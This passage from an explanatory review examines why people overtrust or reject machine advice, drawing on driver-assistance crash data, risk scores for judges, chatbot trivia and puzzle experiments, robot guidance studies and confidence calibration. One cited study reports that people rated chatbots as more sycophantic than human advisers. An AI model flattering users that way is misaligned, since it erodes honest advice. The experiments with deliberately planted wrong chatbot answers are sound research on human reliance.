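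In a separate investigation, NHTSA looked at crashes in which glare or something in the air, such as fog, impaired the Tesla system's cameras. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the problem, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. The agency has since upgraded the investigation, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, asks Tesla for more data. These findings are mainly about the machine. Drivers can see fog for themselves, but they can't see how badly it affects a camera, and they have less reason to take over if the car gives no sign of trouble. (Uncertainty displays in cars are an attempt to give that sign earlier.)

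None of these counts can show how common overtrust is. Manufacturers must report a serious crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it, so the reports include crashes involving attentive drivers who ran out of time, drunk drivers, and drivers who had just taken control, as well as those who trusted the car too much.

Manufacturers also miss crashes. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. The gap is partly due to Tesla's cars usually alerting the company to a crash automatically, which Ford's data programs were not designed to do. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators contacted it. The two companies' counts are therefore weak evidence about whose drivers pay more attention.

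Even a complete count of crashes would not show how often drivers overtrust a system. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, gives the kind of mileage figure that researchers need to calculate a crash rate, but different amounts of overtrust can produce the same crash rate. Suppose a system had 10 crashes in a billion miles, all caused by drivers who trusted it too much. Drivers might have overtrusted it for 1% of those miles and crashed once per million overtrusted miles, or overtrusted it for 10% and crashed once per 10 million. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to observe drivers on trips when nothing goes wrong, as Reagan's team did.

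Crash rates are better suited to showing whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. In a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety comparison of Nissan and BMW models, cited by the NTSB, cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Inattentive drivers may have cancelled out a real benefit, or automated steering may prevent few crashes.

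### Following the satnav

News reports about satellite navigation have similar limits. In a 2017 study, Allen Yilun Lin and colleagues collected and analyzed detailed reports of 158 catastrophic incidents involving personal navigation technology. Missing data about road characteristics contributed to more than 24% of the incidents.

This shows that bad directions contribute to serious accidents, but not every driver who follows them overtrusts the satnav. Someone who drives past a "road closed" sign because the satnav directs them straight on has ignored better information. A lorry driver on an unfamiliar road may have no such information until a low bridge comes into view, when it may be too late to turn around.

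Researchers can use news reports to find map faults that engineers could fix, but not to estimate how often people follow bad directions. Journalists don't write about drivers who notice a mistake and take another road, and they may prefer strange accidents to ordinary ones. Drivers also have a motive to blame the satnav for their own mistakes.

### Judges and officials

Some US courts give judges risk scores to help them decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial, and judges have more authority than almost anyone to reject a machine's advice. In a review of research on these scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues write that many people expected the scores to sharply reduce the number of people in jail. Studies found a much smaller reduction or none, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores.

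That is evidence against general overtrust, but people who resist advice don't always judge it well. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. A Maryland study used a natural experiment much like the one in Allegheny County, except that the errors came from people, who had miscalculated some of the sentences recommended to judges. Like the call workers, the judges caught errors in one direction better than in the other. They tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

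People may also accept advice selectively because it matches what they already believe about a group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. They gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. In all three experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

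In the second experiment, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that they had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results when handling childcare benefits.

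These experiments are weaker evidence about real offices than the Allegheny study. The participants' decisions affected nobody, and officials may be more careful in a survey than on a busy day. The comparison also measures only whether people defer to algorithms more than to experts. If participants overtrusted both equally, the researchers would have found no automation bias.

### Deciding each case or watching for a failure

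Experience, other information and the authority to override a machine may all help the call workers and judges avoid overtrusting it. But the San Antonio driver had all three advantages. He knew his car well, could have seen the Honda by looking up, and could have braked.

A more important difference may be how much the person has to do when the machine is right. Call workers have to make a decision about every call, so they have to look at the case whether or not the score is correct. They also routinely disagree with the tool, and overrode a third of its mandatory flags. A driver supervising a car that almost never fails has nothing to decide for most of a journey. Each time they look away and nothing happens, they have a little more reason to think looking away is safe.

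This explanation is uncertain, because the hotline and the motorway differ in many other ways, including how quickly people have to act. The call workers' resistance may also depend on skills that the tool will gradually make rarer. They were well practised at judging calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people who joined after the tool arrived would override it as readily.

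## Do people follow chatbots in the same way?

Someone who asks a chatbot a question still has to decide what to answer, much as a call worker with a risk score still has to decide about a family. But in two large sets of experiments from 2026, people usually accepted the chatbot's wrong answers, and having the chatbot made them more confident. The two sets are not equally good evidence of overtrust, because they differ in whether people could have spotted the errors.

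### Film questions and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers wanted questions that a chatbot would get wrong, so they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Language models learn largely from text, and people seldom write such details down. Step 3.5 Flash, the model the researchers used, got almost all of the questions wrong.

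Participants answered six questions and could always decline to answer. Only some could consult the AI. The first experiment used the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments showed wrong answers that the researchers had saved from the first. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know". In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer automatically appeared beside every question.

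The researchers reported accuracy only for the last three experiments.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | | |
| Second | 44% | 3% | | |
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
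| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI gave an average rating of 30 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with AI gave an average rating of 76 but got 10% right.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. Paid participants consulted the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and got more questions right. Among people with AI, those who were paid also said "I don't know" more often in the fourth and fifth experiments, though still far less often than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this.

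Under the payment rule, participants lost nothing by saying "I don't know", and answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. Calculated from the published rates, the average loss over the six questions was 36 to 39 cents for paid participants with AI and 3 to 8 cents for those without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Many people would expect a chatbot to answer film trivia correctly. A person who is 30% sure of their own answer, and believes the chatbot is right three times in four, should stop saying "I don't know" even when errors cost money. A film encyclopaedia might have had the same effect, but no group had one for comparison. As in the drone experiments, the participants trusted the machine too much, but their trust may have been reasonable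 given what they knew.

The fall in accuracy is harder to defend. Across the unpaid groups, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Since the researchers assigned people at random, the AI must have made participants miss at least two-thirds of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the scoring was lenient. It accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle's color, and "a car" for the vehicle that a character called Monica drives. The model wrongly said she drives a Fiat 500, when the right answer was a Toyota Aygo, so someone who would have scored a point with "a car" could lose it by copying the model.

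### Puzzles that people could check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a tempting wrong answer, but people could find the error themselves. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

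Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification each time. The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no AI. The third was online with 450 people, who all solved one puzzle without AI for comparison. Some of the online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

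| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People in the first experiment consulted the AI on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer unaided. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

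Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task. The experiments show that people gave the AI's wrong answers, but not how much they thought first. Someone who works out that the ball costs 10 cents, and then sees the assistant agree, has thought about the problem and made a mistake. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed the wrong advice less often. This fits surrender, but it also fits ordinary error, since these people are probably less likely to fall for the tempting answer even without the AI.

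Still, these results are better evidence of overtrust than those from the film questions. Participants had everything they needed to catch the error, and many would have solved the puzzle without the AI.

A second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. But people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). This doesn't support the idea that haste makes people defer to machines, which was one explanation for why people followed the robot in the staged fire at Georgia Tech. However, a countdown on a puzzle is much less stressful than smoke in a hallway.

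Pay and feedback had a larger effect. People who consulted the AI rejected 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20%, and followed its right answers slightly more often. They had become better at telling good advice from bad without becoming more suspicious in general. But they still followed the other 58% of the wrong answers, even though the feedback gave them a chance to learn that the assistant was often wrong.

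Pay and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. As a result, wrong advice lowered their scores by about 19 points compared with having no AI, versus 12 points for people without pay or feedback. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so it is impossible to tell which did more.

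### What engineered errors can show

Researchers plant errors because good models make too few to study easily. This lets them measure how people respond to a wrong answer, as in the trial that gave doctors flawed advice from ChatGPT, but not how often people will get wrong answers in ordinary use.

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues also put their questions to three stronger models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three were often right on five of the six questions, but all failed on the sixth, about Monica's vehicle. One answer was a scooter, another was that she has no car of her own, and the third was the wrong model of Toyota.

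An AI's error rate determines whether access to it helps or harms people overall. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, correct answers from the AI raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 14. If people responded this way in general, an assistant would help on average if it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. The assistant in the experiment was right about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it.

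If the assistant were right 95% of the time and people treated it the same way, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, while someone who copied every answer would solve 95%. Most of their mistakes would come from not asking or from rejecting right answers, so they would be relying on the assistant too little. Whether the same behaviour counts as overreliance or underreliance can therefore depend on how accurate the assistant is.

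But people would probably treat a better assistant somewhat differently. In the earlier cockpit experiment, volunteers monitored automation less well when its reliability was steady, so users of a chatbot that is nearly always right may check it less. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually correct.

### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

Neither set of experiments included a human adviser, so they can't show whether people would have accepted the same errors from a person. Musso and Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared human and AI advisers in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes the method. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI,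 and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake. After receiving a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, they could change the amount.

In all three experiments, the AI's advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but when they received AI advice, it influenced them no less than it influenced others.

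Disliking AI therefore seems to affect whom people ask more than what they do with the answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, however, people who trusted AI more consulted it more often and were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, though, so following the assistant may have raised their ratings.

Musso and Kappes measured how much the advice influenced people but did not test whether it was good, so their results are not enough to establish overtrust. A cautious investor who gives equal weight to two advisers of unknown quality is not obviously making a mistake.

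A conversation may give an AI more influence than a single recommendation does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI, presented as either an AI or a person, tried to change participants' minds. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in arguing with a machine they think they can't persuade. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, so those who don't argue are easier to win over.

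Three further results support this. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that it could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it. It disappeared when people received a message they could not answer. That last result may explain why the AI had no advantage over human advisers in the investment experiments, where people received a recommendation without a debate.

People don't always act on advice they find convincing. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

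A donation depends largely on a person's own values, so people may have felt less need for an expert than they would with a puzzle or an investment. Some advisers may also have argued for giving more and others for giving less, so their effects could have cancelled out in the averages. Whatever the reason, people's trust ratings again did not match their behaviour.

### When the advice contradicts an answer people have already given

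Wrong advice does not always make people more confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems*. Each of the 440 participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. They then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence. Next they saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction, and could revise their answer.

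People were less confident after seeing the estimate, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. So someone could keep their answer but become less confident because of the advice, and measuring reliance alone would miss this.

The results probably differ from those of the quiz experiments because participants saw the advice at a different point. The film and puzzle participants could see the AI's answer before settling on their own, so it could fill a gap or confirm a hunch. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to an answer, and the advice always contradicted it. It is reasonable to become less sure when an adviser who might know better disagrees.

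The larger fall in confidence among those who rejected the advice is harder to interpret. Among people whose confidence tracked their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Those who rejected it therefore probably started out more confident, which left more room for their confidence to drop. No group made a second prediction without seeing advice, so some of the drop might have happened without it.

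### Chatbots compared with robots

None of these experiments gave people the same advice from a chatbot and from a robot. The closest comparison is the online drone experiment, in which people deferred to a text-only machine almost as often as to a humanoid robot. This suggests that having a body adds little to a machine's influence when people are judging a picture. The experiment didn't test whether people would follow written directions towards a fire.

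People accepted 80% of the wrong puzzle answers, and 59% of students at UC Merced followed a robot towards danger, but these figures can't be compared directly. The people with puzzles had chosen to ask, and the wrong answer looked right, whereas the students could see or hear the danger. Whether people ask for advice may matter less than this suggests, though. In the fifth film experiment, "I don't know" answers almost disappeared even though the AI gave its answers unrequested.

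The chatbot experiments rule out fear and reluctance to offend a robot as general explanations for why people follow machines. Participants answering film questions were not frightened, and no robot was present. But like participants in the robot experiments, they had reason to trust the experimenters who supplied the machine. People who use a chatbot at home have no experimenter to vouch for it, but many have seen it give good answers before, which may make them trust it even more.

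## Why do people follow a machine that is wrong, and when do they refuse?

People follow a machine that is wrong mainly because checking takes effort, and they see little reason to check a machine that has usually been right. There is weaker evidence that stress, authority or a humanlike body causes overtrust in general. People are most likely to refuse when they have watched the machine fail at the task at hand, or when they are sure of their own answer. Several causes can affect the same person at once, so experiments are most useful when one cause would produce a different result from the others.

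### Saved effort and divided attention

Researchers used to study automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring automation too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both depend on where people direct their attention. Their model works as a loop:

1. A reliable, consistent system makes people readier to monitor it less, especially if they already tend to trust technology.
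2. Other tasks compete for their attention, so they move some of it away from the automation.
3. They take in less of the information that would reveal an error. They may not look at a gauge, or may look without registering what it shows.
4. The machine is usually right, so nothing bad happens. They learn that they can get by with less checking, and check even less next time.
5. Eventually the machine misses a problem or gives wrong advice, and they make an omission or commission error. If they notice the failure, they watch more closely again.

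The second step has good experimental support. Volunteers in the 1993 flight simulation monitored a steady system well when they had nothing else to do, but poorly when they also had to fly. The third step could explain why some drivers on the test track hit a stationary car while looking at it.

Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because people who copied a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles had only the puzzles to do. But the puzzles still took effort, and people rejected more of the wrong answers when they received pay and feedback. Training can also reduce automation bias. Skitka's students obeyed about a third fewer false instructions after learning about the problem, so Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent it is true only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

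If people make commission errors because they don't check, they should make fewer when the contrary evidence is already in front of them. Skitka tested this with 70 students, who read about an aircraft in trouble. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which gave different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges.

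The students sided with the computer in about half of the choices, and usually followed whichever source was more reliable. But many followed the computer about 12 times out of 18, and many others only about six. Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges, since people who saw both sources showed no general preference for the computer. This is plausible, but the stories also differed from the simulator by stating exactly how often each source was right. The students may have chosen well because they had those figures.

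### A preference for doing something

The same report suggests that students who obeyed a false instruction may have done so because they preferred acting to waiting, a cause that has little to do with machines. The aid in the flight simulator always told students to act, while the gauges usually showed that they should do nothing or take a different action.

To test this, Skitka gave 61 other students a story about a nuclear reactor in which either the computer or the gauges signaled the need for an emergency shutdown and the other source showed no fault. The average scores imply that students followed the shutdown signal almost equally often whichever source it came from, in about 68% of choices when it came from the computer and about 69% when it came from the gauges.

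Preferring a shutdown is partly sensible, because a needless one only cuts off electricity for a few hours. The preference was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity, but it remained when there was no danger to health. In a similar story about a car with a possible engine fault, students preferred to stop if the neighbourhood was safe but had no clear preference if it was dangerous.

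The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning, and the people who followed a robot out of a building, may have been deferring to the machine. But the machine called for action in both cases, so they may instead have preferred doing something to doing nothing. An experiment could separate these explanations by having a machine wrongly tell people to stay where they are. If people obeyed just as often, a preference for action could not be the reason.

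### Trust learned from good results

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, tracked trust as it grew by asking 110 people to imagine going on a 28-day safari and leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day, participants either visited the jungle, where they saw pictures and learned interesting facts, or sat through a dull video of a car trip to a village. The village was the only place where they could find out whether the robot had fed the cat, and call for help if it had not.

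The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant was on safari for those days.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In all, 64 of the 110 cats died. Participants who owned pets in real life lost slightly fewer, but the difference could be due to chance.

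Before the trip, participants had also watched the robot prepare food either well or badly, and read either good or bad customer reviews. Average trust started at 6.5 among those who saw the good demonstration and 3.5 among those who saw the bad one. After a week the figures were 7.6 and 6.8, and the effect of the reviews had disappeared. Neither the demonstration nor the reviews reliably changed how often people checked or how many cats died. More cats died after a good demonstration (64%) than after a bad one (52%), and the study was too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

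People therefore gave a few good results of their own more weight than most of what they had learned beforehand. They learned nothing about the robot on safari days, so the average participant had confirmed only about eight feedings by the end of the third week.

The participants weren't reckless, though. They made nearly 11 trips to the village on average, and 14, or one every other day, would have kept the cat safe whatever the robot did. Checking less after a series of good reports is also reasonable. And participants might have checked less because the car trip was boring and the cat was imaginary, even if their trust hadn't grown.

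The 1993 simulation is better evidence that a machine's record affects how closely people watch it. Volunteers had the same tasks whether the system's reliability was steady or changing, so boredom is unlikely to explain why those with the steady system caught far fewer faults. But a good record can't explain why people followed the robot in the staged fire at Georgia Tech, where half of the participants had only seen it guide them badly.

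### Belief that the machine knows more than it does

People also defer to machines they have only just encountered. In several of the six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from a person. They gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they estimated a quantity from a picture or forecast how popular songs would be. They had not seen the algorithm perform, so they must already have had a good opinion of algorithms.

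This kind of belief probably explains much of the deference in the drone experiments, where online participants rated the robot's ability well above their own. If so, accurate figures about a machine should change what people do, and Skitka's aircraft story supports this.

But people can follow wrong advice even when they don't overestimate the machine. The students in the flight simulator underestimated their aid's reliability, but their estimate of about 82% may still have been high enough to stop them checking. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety publication PSQH, cites research suggesting that people question automation less once they think it is right at least 70% of the time.

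### Authority and shared responsibility

People who share a job may each do less of it. In an experiment Skitka cites, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who did so alone. Users may likewise treat a machine as a partner and leave part of the job to it.

Making people answer for the result can reduce their errors. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The researchers attributed omission errors to poor vigilance, and commission errors both to a failure to take in other information and to a belief that the aid had better judgment. This explanation is more complicated than the one Skitka drew from the aircraft story, but probably better.

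*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time misidentified more targets than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference. But when Mosier and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be accountable, those pilots did no better than the others. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so the instruction may have added little.

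These results don't show that shared responsibility is a separate cause. People who have to justify a decision have more reason to check the machine's advice, so accountability would reduce errors even if people followed the machine only to save effort. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could tell some participants that the machine's maker would take the blame for mistakes, while paying everyone the same for accuracy.

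The effect of authority is equally hard to isolate. In the experiment on mental health emergencies, people followed a biased algorithm that recommended calling the police, but not one that only flagged a feature of the case. They may have treated the recommendation as an order, or they may have followed it because it gave them a ready-made answer, which a flag does not. The direct comparison with a human coach suggests that robots have less authority than people.

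### Stress and time pressure

The evidence is inconsistent on whether stress makes people more likely to follow a machine. Many people abandoned a robot that had failed in an online emergency with a countdown, while everyone followed one through real smoke. A time limit on puzzles did not make people more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

Time pressure made pilots search for less information and reach worse diagnoses. This fits the explanation that people follow machines to avoid the effort of checking, since checking is harder when time is short. Time pressure may therefore increase overtrust only when people would otherwise have checked.

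Nobody has isolated the effect of fear on whether people follow a machine that is wrong. A good test would change only how much danger people believed they were in, keeping the evidence and the time limit the same. That is easy in a written story but would be difficult to do ethically with smoke in a corridor.

### A humanlike body

More students at UC Merced followed a humanoid robot towards danger than followed a non-humanoid one. In the online drone experiment, however, a humanoid had little more influence than a machine that only displayed text. A body may matter more when a machine leads people somewhere than when it judges a picture.

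In *Validating Trust in Human-Robot Interaction Through Virtual Reality*, Rodriguez, Deep and colleagues (2023) tested 119 people who worked with a robot to check packages, either on an ordinary screen or in a headset. They counted a participant as deferring to the robot if scanning a package and deciding what to do with it took less than two seconds in total. They reported more deferring in the headset, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance in their main analysis. Quick decisions may also reflect practice or the different way people handled packages in the headset.

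Mistakes can damage people's view of a robot more when it acts like a human. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, had people talk and make decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that the participants were 50 men and that Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded for half of them. For the rest, it said the same things but stayed still.

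In one task, each man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In another, each man ranked five paintings and could change the order after hearing Pepper's criticism. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic.

The robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their trust in it fell whether or not it was expressive. Brain areas involved in thinking about other people became more active during the expressive robot's errors. Oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, also rose, and men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less. The researchers interpret this as wariness towards a partner who has broken a social rule.

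The evidence that mistakes reduce trust in a robot is stronger than the evidence that they do more harm when the robot is charming. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own account for general readers, reports that errors reduced trust and influence with both robots, and that expressiveness changed how the brain processed the errors. The link from brain activity through oxytocin and trust to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses. Tiredness could also explain part of the drop, because the errors came in the last round. The researchers found some support when they varied the order, but the effects were small.

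This experiment shows that people can turn against a robot quickly when its mistakes are obvious, even if the robot is polite. It doesn't measure overtrust, because choosing a favourite painting has no right answer.

### People who abandon a good machine

Some people refuse a machine they would do better to follow. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Some had first seen the algorithm's forecasts, the human's or both, and others had seen neither. Those who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

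Similarly, in the cat experiment, participants who had read good reviews of the feeding robot trusted it less after it failed than those who had read bad reviews (3.0 compared with 3.9). They may have been more disappointed because they had expected more.

Reluctance to use algorithms can also do harm outside the laboratory. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer forecasting errors, although they may have been better run in other ways.

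People can show algorithm aversion and overtrust at the same time. Aversion means treating a machine's advice worse than the same advice from a person, while overtrust means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify. Someone who follows a bad robot, but less readily than they would follow an equally bad human guide, shows both. Logg and colleagues found that people prefer advice from algorithms, but this doesn't show that people overtrust it, since the advice may deserve the extra weight.

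Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured the combined effect of trusting AI too much and too little in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were better when people created something, such as a text or an image.

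People working with an AI did better than people alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The earlier arithmetic for checking advice predicts this if people are poor at spotting the machine's errors. The overall average can't show how much of the loss comes from following the AI too often and how much from refusing it too often, since either would lower the score.

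### What decides whether people follow or refuse

The experiments look less contradictory once it is clear what people had seen and what they could do instead.

| Experiment | Errors people had seen | What refusing involved | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (*Algorithm Aversion*) | Forecasts like those they would bet on | Choosing a human forecaster | Chose the algorithm less often |
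| Estimates (Logg and colleagues) | None | Giving the advice less weight | Gave an algorithm more weight than a person |
| Decisions with Pepper (Topoglu and colleagues) | Bad arguments during the same task | Keeping their own choice | Followed it much less |
| Staged fire at Georgia Tech | A detour to a conference room | Finding their own way out | All followed it |

People seem to lose trust in a machine after an error mainly when they see the error and it concerns the task they are about to hand over. This fits the results from both the forecasts and the staged fire, but it doesn't explain why most students at UC Merced followed a robot whose navigation errors they had seen.

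People can only stop trusting a machine because of its errors if they find out about them. Participants in the drone experiments never learned whether they had been right, and people who skip a check don't see what it would have revealed. But feedback doesn't always improve judgment. Rodriguez and colleagues gave people a report on their own accuracy and speed halfway through their work with each robot. Afterward, people with a robot that was right 91% of the time sent off more packages when it raised no alarm, but they also obeyed its alarms less. People with a robot that was right only half the time obeyed its alarms more, although these were worthless. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that this one report was enough for people to adjust to a robot's reliability. The simplest explanation, however, is that the first group became more willing to send packages and the second more willing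 to reject them, whatever the robot advised.

People are probably more likely to follow a machine when the task is hard and they are less sure of their own judgment. Adults ignored robots that were wrong about the length of a line, but often deferred to a robot about a picture they had only glimpsed. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also gave the advice less weight than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result, which suggests that confidence protects people from bad advice only when it is justified.

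Refusing is also easier when people have an alternative. At the Harvard residences, people could refuse the robot by walking on, and most of those who were alone with the undisguised one did. People who refused a robot's guidance in a smoky building would have had to choose another route and risk being wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. This suggests that some people refuse because they have to accept or reject the algorithm's answer whole.

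However, people don't always refuse a machine's advice even when refusing is easy. People answering film questions could say "I don't know" without penalty, but almost none did once a chatbot had offered an answer. No experiment has varied the effort of refusing while keeping the machine, its errors and the danger the same. Researchers could test this in the UC Merced simulation by marking the safe exit clearly for some participants and making others search for it.

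## What would an honest signal of a machine's limits look like?

An honest signal of a machine's limits would show people how likely the machine is to be right in each case. The robot in the drone experiments correctly warned participants that it could be wrong, but the same warning covered all 12 rounds, so it could not help them choose which of the robot's judgments to reject.

### Calibration and resolution

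A machine's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For *N* answers sorted into groups of size *n*, the error is the sum over all groups of (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|.

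A confidence signal can have a calibration error of zero without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a machine can achieve zero error by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Such a machine has no resolution, meaning that its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

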